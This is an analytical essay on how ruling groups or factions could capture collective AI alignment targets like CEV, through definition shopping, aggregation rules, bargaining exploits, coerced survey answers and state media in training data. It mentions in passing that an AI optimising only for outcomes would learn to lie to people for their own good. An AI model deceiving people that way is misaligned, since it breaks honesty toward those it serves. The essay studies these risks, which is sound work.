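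Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights that no claimed volition may override, though such a list is an obvious protection. When a questioner worried that an extrapolated majority of 80 percent might disenfranchise the other 20 percent, he replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and that most people might not. He said that if he wrote a bill of rights into the first procedure, he would be taking over the world, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guessed that humanity's volition would add its own bill of rights later.

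Rousseau also thought the Sovereign did not need to give its subjects guarantees, but his reason was that a people could not wish to harm its own members. Yudkowsky lacks that confidence and relies instead on the builders' power to refuse to switch the system on. His argument is strong when well-meaning builders overrate their own wisdom, especially if nobody could later amend their list, but much weaker if the builders are the danger. Someone who expected a ruling group to write the definition might gladly accept a list of ten rights even if three were mistaken.

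### More than one better self

Moral philosophers sometimes call an imagined, better-informed version of a person an *ideal adviser*. If one person can have several ideal advisers who disagree, a ruling group can choose among their answers without saying anything false, which it could not do if there were only one answer to what that person would want.

Suppose Ana wishes she were more loyal and more honest, and her brother has been stealing from his employer. If the AI first makes the imagined Ana more loyal, she may no longer want to be honest at her family's expense, and she keeps his secret. If it first makes her more honest, she may stop admiring the kind of loyalty that covers up a theft, and she reports him. Ana knows all the facts in both cases, and only the order of the changes differs.

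Yudkowsky says it makes no sense to ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier", because "flongy" is a made-up word and answering the question already requires a definition of it. The same is true of wisdom. An AI has to start from some other standard, such as greater knowledge, apply it, and then ask the improved person what wisdom is. It can repeat this until the answer stops changing, but different starting points might lead to different final answers, as they do with Ana.

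CEV partly addresses this through spread, which is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. An honest AI would report that Ana's wishes about her brother are unsettled and leave the question open. This safeguard works only if the definition allows both orders. If the builders require the AI to apply loyalty first, it will confidently predict that she would keep quiet, and nobody will see that another answer was possible.

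Some people's present wishes give an AI very little to start from. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby may have nothing in its mind that amounts to wanting to become an ordinary adult. If an AI followed the baby's wishes too literally, it might turn the baby into a much more powerful infant. He therefore prefers a procedure in which other people's wishes also affect what happens to the baby. This is sensible for babies, but it means other people sometimes have to supply the aims. A government could say much the same of Fred the hunter-gatherer, who needs years of education before he has any view on how to write an AI. Whoever chose his teachers would strongly influence that view.

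Berlin began his lecture by observing that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, which experts or machines can settle. He thought that anyone who expects reason or revolution to end political conflict must believe that politics can become a technical matter. Yudkowsky hopes for something similar on a smaller scale. He wants to define the question so that the answer is "a question of simple fact", but even if he succeeds, people will still disagree about the definition.

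### Shopping for a definition

A ruling group can try several respectable definitions of what people would want and keep the one it likes, so it doesn't have to invent a biased one. Suppose a party wants to require newspapers to have a government licence. Only 35 of the country's 100 citizens agree, and the party needs a majority of their idealised selves to agree. It privately tests four definitions.

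| What the imagined citizens are like | Public justification | Support for licences |
|---|---|---|
| They know the relevant facts | False beliefs should not decide policy | 41 |
| They know the facts and have thought about them for a year | First reactions are unreliable | 38 |
| They know the facts and have lost desires they disown, such as a taste for scandal | Nobody wants to be ruled by impulses they regret | 47 |
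| They know the facts and have discussed them for ten years with their neighbours | People form their values together | 56 |

The party deceives people by publishing only the last definition and its result and hiding the other three results. Everything it publishes is true, and CEV itself includes a clause about people growing up together, so a critic who sees only the published version may find nothing wrong with it.

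Information theory gives a rough measure of this power. A choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits of influence, so each doubling adds one bit. Yudkowsky's three tries carry about 1.6 bits, and the party's four carry 2. Four settings with two options each are enough to produce sixteen definitions, which carry 4 bits.

How much the party gains from having several options depends on how often a reasonable definition favours it. Suppose each definition has an independent one-in-five chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of *n* definitions favours the party is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20 percent for one definition, 49 percent for three and 97 percent for sixteen. Real definitions would overlap, so extra ones would usually help less than this. Still, a party with a weak case could probably find some version of the people that agreed with it.

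Yudkowsky permits a small search for a definition under which people's wishes agree, but he sets strict conditions on it. The search must stop at the first adequate definition. It may consider only whether people's wishes agree, not what those wishes are, and it must not force agreement where there is none. Someone must check the result before the AI acts on it. A party that followed these rules could not choose a definition because it favoured licences.

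But a search for agreement may have its own bias. Imagined people who spend longer under the same influences will probably become more alike, so the search may favour definitions that involve heavy social pressure. The party could also list only the definitions that suit it. Even a well-meant change can introduce the builders' own views. Yudkowsky considers a version that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred, and asks where the builders got the idea that compassion is better. He would rather have the AI learn that from people's own wish to be better.

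Builders could publish the full list of definitions, and the order in which they will try them, before running any. Kazeev and Phan similarly recommend that evaluators of AI advice commit to a measure of success before seeing any output. Publishing the list first would expose a party that changed its definition after an unwelcome result, but not one that had already tried the definitions in secret, perhaps on a smaller model.

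### A floor under people's wishes

Developers could forbid some conduct regardless of what anyone claims people want, instead of policing the definition. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that would do this. Its structure comes from constrained optimisation, the search for the best option among those that break no rules. The AI tries to solve the user's actual problem as competently as it can within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It cannot break any of these limits to get a better outcome, and it refuses if no useful answer stays within them.

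Honesty is the limit most relevant to claims about a "real" self. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI that cared only about results would learn to lie for people's own good, since a patient may keep taking a medicine if someone exaggerates how well it works. Their AI could choose what to emphasize, as an honest doctor does, but could not make anything up. Berlin, drawing on Kant, likewise held that deceiving people for their own benefit treats them as less than human. An honest AI could not tell the 60 citizens that they had chosen a state religion. It would have to say that the government had chosen it for them, so they would still be coerced, but the coercion would no longer be disguised as their own choice.

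The limits are less useful when the claim is about imagined people. Kazeev and Phan test honesty by comparing a model's statements with its internal estimates, so a model that repeats the party's doctrine would pass if training had made its internal estimates match. Accuracy tests should catch false statements about the economy or about what citizens say today, but not false statements about what citizens would want after ten more years of discussion.

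The floor also contains no right to be left alone. Berlin describes a liberal tradition that protects a minimum area of personal freedom from any authority, and cites Benjamin Constant, who wanted guarantees for religion, opinion, expression and property. Freedom of worship has no external benchmark, so it does not qualify for Kazeev and Phan's list. If the party imposed its religion through a published law and applied it equally to everyone, the floor would not clearly forbid an AI from helping.

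The case for the floor also relies partly on a claim about what people would want. Kazeev and Phan describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to have, rather than the flattering answers they reward in practice. A politician could defend a doctrine in the same way. Kazeev and Phan's claim is easier to trust because people already say that they value honesty in an AI, so it goes only a little beyond their stated views. Kazeev and Phan also respond to the objection that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They acknowledge that they write from within a tradition, but say that each item has a benchmark outside it.

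### Whether lawfulness lets rulers back in

Lawfulness is the part of the floor that a ruling group can most easily exploit, because the group may control the law. Kazeev and Phan try to prevent this by defining lawfulness as predictable rules that apply impersonally to citizens and the state. Their AI would not have to carry out every lawful request, but it could not fabricate evidence, arrange bribes or help anyone gain arbitrary power. These requirements would hinder many ruling groups, which often depend on secrecy and selective enforcement. Their AI would also do better than one that copied local habits. In a 2019 survey they cite, 54 percent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services, and an AI trained on local practice might help people do this.

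The protection is much weaker when the law controls what the AI says. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require false statements. The European "right to be forgotten" is of the first kind, since it can oblige a search engine to leave out certain results about a person. They say developers should comply with laws that require silence, interpret them as narrowly as possible, and tell users that the law affected the answer. If the law forbids telling users, developers should publish a general description of the restrictions. When a government demands a false statement, the AI should decline to discuss the subject if the law allows that.

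Some governments require an AI to endorse particular claims. If those claims are false, no answer can satisfy both the law and the limits requiring accuracy and honesty. Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers must then obey or leave the market, and note that both happen. So the limits hold only for developers who are willing to lose the market, and a company based in that country may be unable to leave. Kazeev and Phan also concede that the limits cannot be absolute in practice. They would hold an AI to a higher standard of integrity than the society around it and raise that standard as institutions allow, but a ruling group that controls those institutions can keep it low.

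A stricter version would rank honesty above the law. The AI would stay silent on a subject rather than repeat a falsehood the law required, even where silence was illegal, and the developer would accept the penalty. Rulers could no longer use the floor to justify official falsehoods, though they could still ban that AI and license one that complied.

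## Capture through the rule that combines values

An AI that counts every living person and knows exactly what each of them would want must still turn billions of conflicting wishes into one decision. It does this with an *aggregation rule*, which is a procedure for voting, summing or bargaining. The rule can give control to a faction even if nobody has tampered with the list of people or the account of their wishes. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, finds this fault in three very different rules. Majority voting favours the larger side even if its wishes are mild. A common way of adding up people's values favours those who reject almost every outcome, and one form of bargaining favours those who want to hurt others.

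### A majority that holds together

Prasad's *Rational group decision making* defines a *Condorcet winner* as an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. A voting rule meets the *Condorcet criterion* if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. This sounds like a minimal requirement of democracy, because if the rule picked any other option, a majority would prefer the Condorcet winner to it.

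But if 51 percent of people put the same option first, it wins every one-on-one vote by at least 51 to 49, and every rule that meets the criterion must pick it. Suppose 51 of 100 citizens belong to one congregation, find the other congregation's bells slightly annoying, and rank a law closing its temples first. If the law benefits each of them by one point and harms each of the other 49 by a hundred, the total gain is 51 points and the total loss is 4,900. The law still passes, because the result depends only on the order in which people rank the options. Under Yudkowsky's coherence rules, how strongly the 49 object would at least count.

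Elected governments decide many things by majority without destroying their minorities, partly because majorities change. People who lose a vote on taxes may win one on schools, and there is another election in a few years. An AI that held a single vote on what should replace it would give the losers no second chance.

A majority also has to stay together, and greed alone won't ensure that. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal vote on how to divide 100 coins. Ann and Ben could agree to take 50 each, but Ann and Cal would both prefer 60 for Ann and 40 for Cal. Ben and Cal would then both prefer 40 for Ben and 60 for Cal, and Ann and Ben would both prefer to return to 50 each. Every division loses to some other division, so there is no Condorcet winner and the Condorcet criterion doesn't require any particular division. A shared religion, nationality or party can instead give a majority a common first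 choice.

At least one AI system already uses a rule of this kind. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might endorse and chooses among them using the Schulze method, which meets the Condorcet criterion. A slight majority can therefore override a minority's objections to the wording. Such an override matters much less for a group statement than it would for the goal of a superintelligence.

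### Adding up what people value

An AI could give weight to strong feelings by adding up *utilities*, numbers that represent how much each person values each outcome. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to do so. If every person and the group as a whole choose consistently among gambles, and the group agrees with its members whenever they all agree, then the group must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A reader of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post, considered this result more relevant to CEV than Kenneth Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem. But Harsanyi's theorem does not set the weights, which determine who gets their way.

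Utilities have no common unit. If Ana rates a holiday at 3 and a bicycle at 1, she could also write 300 and 100, since both pairs describe the same choices. Someone has to put everyone's numbers on one scale before adding them. One natural way is to give each person's numbers equal *variance*, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Nobody can then gain influence by writing larger numbers.

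Cederborg objects that equal variance gives enormous influence to people with very narrow wishes. Suppose a person likes a fraction *p* of the options equally and is indifferent among the rest. If each liked option scores 1 and each of the rest scores 0, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation gives everyone a variance of 1, and the gap between a liked option and one of the rest becomes 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

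For someone who likes half the options, *p* is ½ and the gap is 2. For someone who likes only one option, *p* is 1/*n* and the gap is *n*/√(*n* − 1), which is about √*n* when there are many options. If that person's favourite is up against an option that all their opponents like, the favourite adds about √*n* to the total and the alternative adds 2 for each opponent, so one person outvotes about √*n*/2 opponents.

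| Number of options | Scaled gap for someone who values only one | Opponents that person outvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | about 5 |
| 10,000 | about 100 | about 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁰ | about 16 billion | about 8 billion |

In the last row, one person could overrule the rest of humanity. That takes a huge number of options, but 68 independent yes-or-no choices create enough, and a superintelligence would face many more choices. The figures illustrate how the rule works and don't estimate anyone's real influence, since hardly anybody is equally dissatisfied with every possible future except one.

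Political parties can come closer to this than individuals do. Suppose a party has a programme of 20 yes-or-no demands, and its members consider anything less than the whole programme worthless. They then like about one option in a million, so each has a gap of about 1,024 and can outvote 512 flexible citizens. A milder supporter who values each demand separately has a gap of only about 9 between the whole programme and none of it. The rule thus gives the dogmatic member more than a hundred times the milder supporter's influence over the same programme. Whoever draws up the options can also change the result. If an official expands a list of 100 options to 10,000 by adding trivial variations, someone who still likes only one of them goes from a gap of 10 to a gap of 100, while citizens who like half of the additions stay at 2.

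Equal variance also protects people in some cases. Someone who detests one of *n* outcomes and likes all the others has a gap of √*n* against it, and could cancel the influence of one persecutor who wants only that outcome. This protection weakens when persecution can take many forms. If a million options include 1,000 ways of persecuting someone, and the victim detests them all equally, the victim's gap against each is only about 32. A persecutor who wants only one of them has a gap of 1,000 and outvotes 31 such victims.

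### Bargaining against a lottery

Arbital suggests using a *parliamentary model*, in which people bargain over the outcome, to settle the disagreements that remain after extrapolation. Bostrom proposed the model in 2009 to help one person choose between conflicting moral theories. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, and delegates who care greatly about one question can give up influence on others to win it. In Arbital's example, few people would gain much from hurting animals after a superintelligence had provided for human needs, so a small number of vegans who cared strongly should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI.

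*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), an earlier post by Cederborg, examines how these negotiations would work. The AI gives each person a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each proposal's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the AI actually counts the votes normally. The imaginary lottery gives minorities something to bargain with, because a proposal with 1 percent of the votes would have a 1 percent chance of winning. Without it, Cederborg notes, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. If the delegates fail to agree, they expect a lottery that amounts to a *random dictator*, in which one person drawn by lot decides everything.

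Now suppose that 1 percent of people are fanatics who want everyone else to suffer. Everyone else values a good future at 1, a world without superintelligence at 0, and the fanatics' future at −100, because the fanatics would make it a hundred times as bad as the good future is good. If the talks fail, everyone else expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so the other 99 percent would let the fanatics have the whole future in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. If the fanatics could make their future a thousand times as bad, the expected value would fall to −9.01, and the delegates would accept an outcome that hurt people, as long as it was less terrible. The 99 percent could easily have outvoted the fanatics in the real count, but the rules forbid their delegates to use that advantage in bargaining.

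If fanatics make up a share *q* of the population, the lottery becomes worse than nothing for everyone else once the fanatics' future is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times as bad as the good future is good. A reader of Cederborg's post pointed out that the problem can arise among five people dividing cake and spankings, if one of them is a sadist. The lottery is then worse than nothing for the other four if the sadist's plan is more than four times as bad as cake is good. If one person in a million is a fanatic, the threshold is almost a million, but a superintelligence might be able to produce suffering on that scale.

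The calculation gives the most the delegates would concede. How much they actually concede depends on how the two sides divide the benefits of an agreement, and fanatics might settle for less than the maximum. A deal is also possible only if the fanatics would accept a lesser punishment for certain in place of a small chance of the worst one. But this rule still gives people a stronger bargaining position the more harm they sincerely want to do.

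Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in his 2023 note on the Arbital article. Using the same figures of 1 percent and 100 times, he agreed that such people could "steal the entire future". He considered this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The published proposal contained this mistake even though no one hostile wrote it, so a ruling group that noticed it first could have adopted the proposal unchanged and called it fair.

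### Allowing only changes that hurt nobody

One proposed fix starts the negotiations from the world as it would be without a superintelligence. The AI could then take only actions that were *Pareto improvements*, which make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, suggested that the random dictator should choose only among these improvements. The dictator could not choose to hurt heretics, because that would make them worse off.

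Cederborg answers that there might be no improvements to choose from, and that two people out of billions would be enough to rule them out. In Cederborg's example, Bob sincerely believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI that fails to do so is wicked. He would rather have no superintelligence than let a wicked one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who does not want to be punished. An AI that punishes Dave makes Dave worse off, and one that spares him makes Bob worse off, so the rule allows neither.

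A commenter saw only a 20 percent chance that objections like Bob's would rule out every improvement. Bob might change his mind after extrapolation, or the AI might avoid his objection by building a successor that couldn't punish Dave and so had no duty to. The commenter also saw an 80 percent chance that a parliament of perfectly informed people would find an ingenious way out. Cederborg replies that Bob would consider building such a successor just as wicked as sparing Dave directly. Ingenuity doesn't help either, because the rules fix the list of permitted actions before the delegates negotiate. If the delegates could bend the rules to lengthen the list, the fanatics' delegates could use the same tricks to put punishment back on it.

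Cederborg also argues against leaving people like Bob out until some improvement exists. The outcome would then depend mostly on people much like Bob who were barely willing to accept a bribe, and they would demand a say in how others live. He also opposes choosing an extrapolation method in order to make Bob harmless. Such a method would have to rewrite Bob's whole morality in ways that would horrify him, and it might have unexpected effects on everyone else.

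Cederborg's argument is convincing for strict Pareto improvements, because billions of people almost certainly include someone like Bob. But if the list of such improvements is empty, the AI does nothing, which is much safer than a victory for fanatics. The greater capture risk is that the starting point protects whoever already has power. A dictator loses something when his subjects gain the vote, so freeing them is not a Pareto improvement. If he could accept only changes that left him at least as powerful as before, the AI might make his subjects healthier and richer but could never free them, even if he was not a fanatic and tampered with nothing.

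### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg prefers to give people special influence over wishes about them. In his 2023 modification, the AI ignores a wish about a person unless the wish reflects concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI's taking it into account. The fanatics can no longer threaten heretics, because the AI would discard the fanatics' wish to punish them before any bargaining began.

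The modification works well in the case of slavery. The AI would ignore an owner's wish to keep his slaves, because the slaves would not approve of it, but it would count other people's wish to free them, which shows concern for their well-being. The modification also avoids the contradiction between Bob and Dave because it gives neither of them a veto over the outcome. Bob can still object to a world in which Dave is safe, but the AI gives no weight to the part of his objection that calls for Dave's punishment.

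A ruling group could exploit the words "about" and "well-being". An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture saves a heretic's soul, and a party may say that prison will cure a dissident of false ideas. The wish to torture or imprison could then pass as concern for the victim, so the rule needs a definition of well-being that persecutors can't write. Dropping the exception for well-being would prevent this, but the AI would then ignore a mother's wish for her small child to recover unless it could establish that the child approved. The word "about" is also unclear in the many ordinary disputes that involve several people. A wish to lower the rent in a street concerns both tenants and landlords, and the rule doesn't specify which of them must approve.

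Cederborg presents such influence as necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also concludes, much more broadly, that any AI which does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, puts each individual at extreme risk. Steve's vote is one among billions, so he has almost no control over which wishes about him the AI adopts. This is a good reason to test every proposal against a hated individual, but it doesn't show that all such targets would harm Steve. Most people may wish him well or not care about him, and the danger depends on how much weight the rule gives to those who hate him.

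### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two famous theorems show that no voting rule has every property people might want. Arrow's theorem, which he published in its first form in 1950, applies when at least two people rank at least three options. Arrow considered four conditions:

- The rule must give a complete and consistent group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
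- If everyone ranks A above B, the group must too.
- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank A against B.
- No single person's preferences may settle every question regardless of what everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Prasad illustrates the third condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, with flavours such as chocolate, strawberry and vanilla. Adding or removing a third flavour should not change the group's choice between the other two. Majority voting breaks the first condition when its results form a cycle, as they did with Ann, Ben and Cal.

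The theorem doesn't show that a faction can capture every rule, or that all rules are equally bad. A rule may fail one condition in a harmless way or only in unusual cases. For example, if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites Arrow to support his view that nobody can merge people's values without sacrificing someone's interests. That view may be true, but Arrow's conditions concern the consistency of the group's choices and don't measure how badly anyone fares.

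Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so a rule based on strength of preference can escape it. But comparing strength between people requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can bring the problem back. Scaling everyone's preferences to equal variance violates the independence condition, because adding options changes everyone's scale and can reverse the group's choice between two options that were already on the list. The official who added 9,900 trivial variations exploited this.

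The other theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, is about lying. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, people may submit any ranking, and at least three options can win. Then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise, or whether people could recognise them without knowing how everyone else will vote. It also doesn't cover drawing one ballot at random, which uses chance and gives nobody a reason to lie. That makes this method, known as random dictatorship, look like a fair starting point for bargaining, but it does nothing to restrain people who honestly want something terrible.

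An idealised target partly avoids the problem, since an AI that could read people's minds would not need them to vote. An elicited target lacks this protection because it depends on what people choose to tell the AI. All three of Cederborg's cases assume that everyone's wishes are sincere.

### Combining the answers of human raters

Developers who train a model on human feedback are combining people's values, often without deliberately choosing a rule. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and the developer fits a standard scoring model to their pooled comparisons, the scoring model ranks the answers by how many comparisons they win. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it.

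A disciplined minority can manipulate this rule. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a question about a strike. Answers A and B take different sides, and C is nonsense. Fifty-five raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 prefer B to A and A to C.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 155 | 145 | 0 |
| The 45 falsely rank C above A | 110 | 145 | 45 |

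When the 45 lie, B wins and the model learns to give their preferred answer. A developer might notice that so many people had favoured nonsense, but C could just as easily be a reasonable answer that nobody would be surprised to see them choose. A rule that met the Condorcet criterion would resist this trick, because 55 raters still place A above both rivals. But switching to such a rule may also give the majority more power, since those 55 would win every similar dispute, however little they cared about it.

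*Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, argues that majority voting, averaging and training one reward model on varied feedback oversimplify disagreement. It studies ways of finding common ground that use more information, such as people's stated concerns, how uncertain they are and how their reasons relate. The extra information could help a developer distinguish a mild preference from a serious objection. It would also give an organised group more to misreport, since people can exaggerate concerns as easily as they can misstate rankings.

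### Rights that a majority cannot remove

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes how a majority might abuse CEV even if the AI worked as designed. He imagines that only 20 percent of people care about niceness, even after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might approve a rule letting anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The 80 percent would lose nothing under this rule, so it would pass. They might also rewrite the initial procedure to include only themselves, or make sure that the other 20 percent grew up to be equally selfish. Yudkowsky calls this outcome "a real possibility".

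A bill of rights in the first procedure could rule out such results. Yudkowsky refused to write one, partly because he feared that any addition would complicate the design and might forbid something that made more sense than he realised. His questioner pointed out that minorities could have rights over themselves without ruling anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that this would build a system of individual wishes into the structure, and so make a moral choice on humanity's behalf.

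But leaving out a bill of rights is also a choice by the programmers, since it leaves every right to the aggregation rule. A right to be free from torture would help under all three of Cederborg's rules. Neither a majority nor an all-or-nothing faction could override it, however people ranked the options. It would also protect people in the parliament if it limited what the imaginary random dictator could do. If it applied only to the final agreement, the threat of torture could still frighten delegates into giving up everything else.

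Yudkowsky expected humanity's volition to add a bill of rights later, and this bill might bind every future system even if people changed their minds. It could protect minorities very well, but only if the first majority wanted it to. A majority that had just excluded 20 percent of the population could use the same power to make the exclusion permanent.

### Starting with individuals

Another way to prevent majority tyranny is to give each person an AI, or a part of the world, that follows only their wishes. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one. He called the move from a collective system to an individual one a "one-way hatch", because separate individuals could never revise the rules between them. He said that if the only possible move were from an individual system to a collective one, he would have chosen to start with individuals. He also admitted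 that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a first procedure that allows coercion.

The programmers of an individual system would have to decide at the outset who counts as an individual, while a collective system could start with the people alive today and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. Some people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would call rescue if the AI extrapolated them alone. Yudkowsky suspected that most people would want to help them anyway, and he asked his critics whether they were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority".

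His argument assumes that a collective system can still be turned into an individual one later. That happens only if those who control the system agree, and a ruling majority has little reason to. If it rewrites the procedure to count only its own members, the people it excludes can't vote themselves back in. An individual system can make a mistake in the programmers' rules permanent, and a collective one can do the same with a majority's decision to shut everyone else out. Someone who fears a ruling group more than a programmer's mistake has good reason to prefer the individual system.

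Yampolskiy divides the alignment problem into learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that follows the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first part. His proposal, which is extreme, avoids the second by giving each person a simulated universe that adjusts to their values. People might live there as software copies or in their present bodies, with robots looking after their physical needs. They could be kings, slaves or villains, undo actions they regretted, and perhaps forget that they were in a simulation. They could also visit one another, or share a universe if they agreed on its values and "divorce" later if they wished.

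Shared universes partly answer Yudkowsky's objection, since people who began alone could form communities by consent. They still could not change the rules of the physical world that all the simulations depended on. Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligence would act as the operating system there and divide resources among the universes. The proposal leaves far fewer conflicts for an aggregation rule to settle, but it still needs one because energy and computing power are limited. If two people each wanted half of the total and a third wanted a quarter, the AI would have to decide between them. Whoever controlled the operating system could also switch off anyone's universe.

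Private universes could also allow the cruelty that Yudkowsky feared from a selfish majority. An owner who wanted to be a villain would need victims. Yampolskiy describes a version in which the other inhabitants are characters without consciousness, but if they were conscious, each universe could contain a population whose wishes did not count. A rule against creating conscious inhabitants would prevent this, but it would establish a right that no owner could override, of the kind Yudkowsky refused to write.

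Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for everyone except people who value making the system worse for others. He accepts that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's universes or the physical world, and leaves the security of the machinery to future work. A simulation would not satisfy Bob, who cares about what happens to the real Dave, or a government that wanted to rule real people.

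## Capture through control of what people say and what models read

Every aggregation rule needs evidence about what people value, so a government can change the result by controlling that evidence. In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, suppose the party jails a few preachers, and 15 of the 60 people who want freedom of worship then tell interviewers that they favour the state religion. An accurate count of everyone's answers now gives the party a majority of 55 to 45, even though it has not interfered with the laboratory, the list of people who count or the voting rule.

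Fear changes what people say but not what they want, while censorship and schooling can change their wants too. A government can also fill the web with its own text, which misleads any AI model that learns about people from web text.

### What people say when they are afraid

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* includes a passage from his book that defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. A government that looks unshakeable can therefore lose its support after a minor event.

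Suppose ten villagers all dislike their governor. Two of them will complain only after one other person has. The third will complain only after two others have, the fourth after three, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. At first nobody complains, so a surveyor records all ten as supporters. Then a tax collector insults one of the first two, who complains anyway, and within a day the other nine have joined in. An AI that took its target from the survey would still act on the governor's behalf.

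Researchers try to measure falsification with *list experiments*, which let people express a view without revealing it to the interviewer. In January 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, asked one random group of Russians how many of three named politicians they supported, but not which ones. They asked another group the same question with Vladimir Putin added to the list. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, and the difference of 0.81 implies that 81 percent supported Putin. When the researchers asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him, so few people seemed to be lying.

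Later surveys found bigger gaps, but the researchers also found bigger gaps when they checked the method with similar lists for Fidel Castro, whom Russians have little reason to fear criticising. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) used lists in an online survey of 1,602 people in China.

| What people were asked about | Support when asked directly | Support by list experiment | Gap in points |
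|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 48% | 21 |
| Castro, in Russia, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, in Russia, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| China's central government, 2018 | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Local government in China, 2018 | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Ending China's presidential term limit, 2018 | 59.6% | about 37% | 22.6 |

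The gap for Castro suggests that people undercount when a list gets longer, regardless of who is on it. Frye and colleagues therefore think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls implied, though they can't rule out some falsification. The same undercounting could inflate the Chinese gaps, but it would not easily explain why the gap for the term limit is four times the gap for local government. People had more reason to be careful about the term limit, which the government had abolished only weeks before the survey. Earlier list experiments on trust in China's leaders found gaps of 4 to 28 points. *In Search of Self-Censorship* calls the evidence for falsification under authoritarian rule limited, but it cites a study in which Chinese citizens' answers to sensitive and less sensitive questions diverged after a local political purge.

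So fear distorts answers by an amount that varies with the question and nobody can measure precisely. Even a perfect list experiment would be little help to the designers of a collective-value target, because it estimates how many people hold a view but conceals who they are. A rule that weighs each person's wishes against other people's requires that information. List experiments also cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Klingefjord and colleagues did not test threats from tyrants in their American trial.

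### Views formed by censorship and schooling

A list experiment reduces the effect of fear on people's answers, but not the other influences on their opinions. On Nicholson and Huang's figures, a majority of Chinese people sincerely trust the central government. That trust might come from rising incomes, from newspapers that don't report officials' failures, or from a habit of deference. The survey has some evidence of deference, because people who generally adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than people who don't. This suggests that expressing distrust breaks a social norm as well as being risky. The doubts about the term limit show that the trust is conditional.

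Falsified preferences can also become sincere over time. If everyone in the village praises the governor, a child who grows up there may conclude that he deserves it. Nobody has threatened her, and she would praise him even in a secret ballot.

An elicited target would record that answer as given. The same problem arises with people who have adapted to deprivation and ask for little, but here a ruling group can cause the adaptation on purpose.

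### State media in the training data

Language models learn by predicting text, mostly from the web, and a state that controls the press also controls much of the web text in the country's language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies on whether this affects the models' answers.

They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages, for long overlaps in wording with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is some 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.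 Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers gave several of these models the first half of phrases typical of this state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the material in training.

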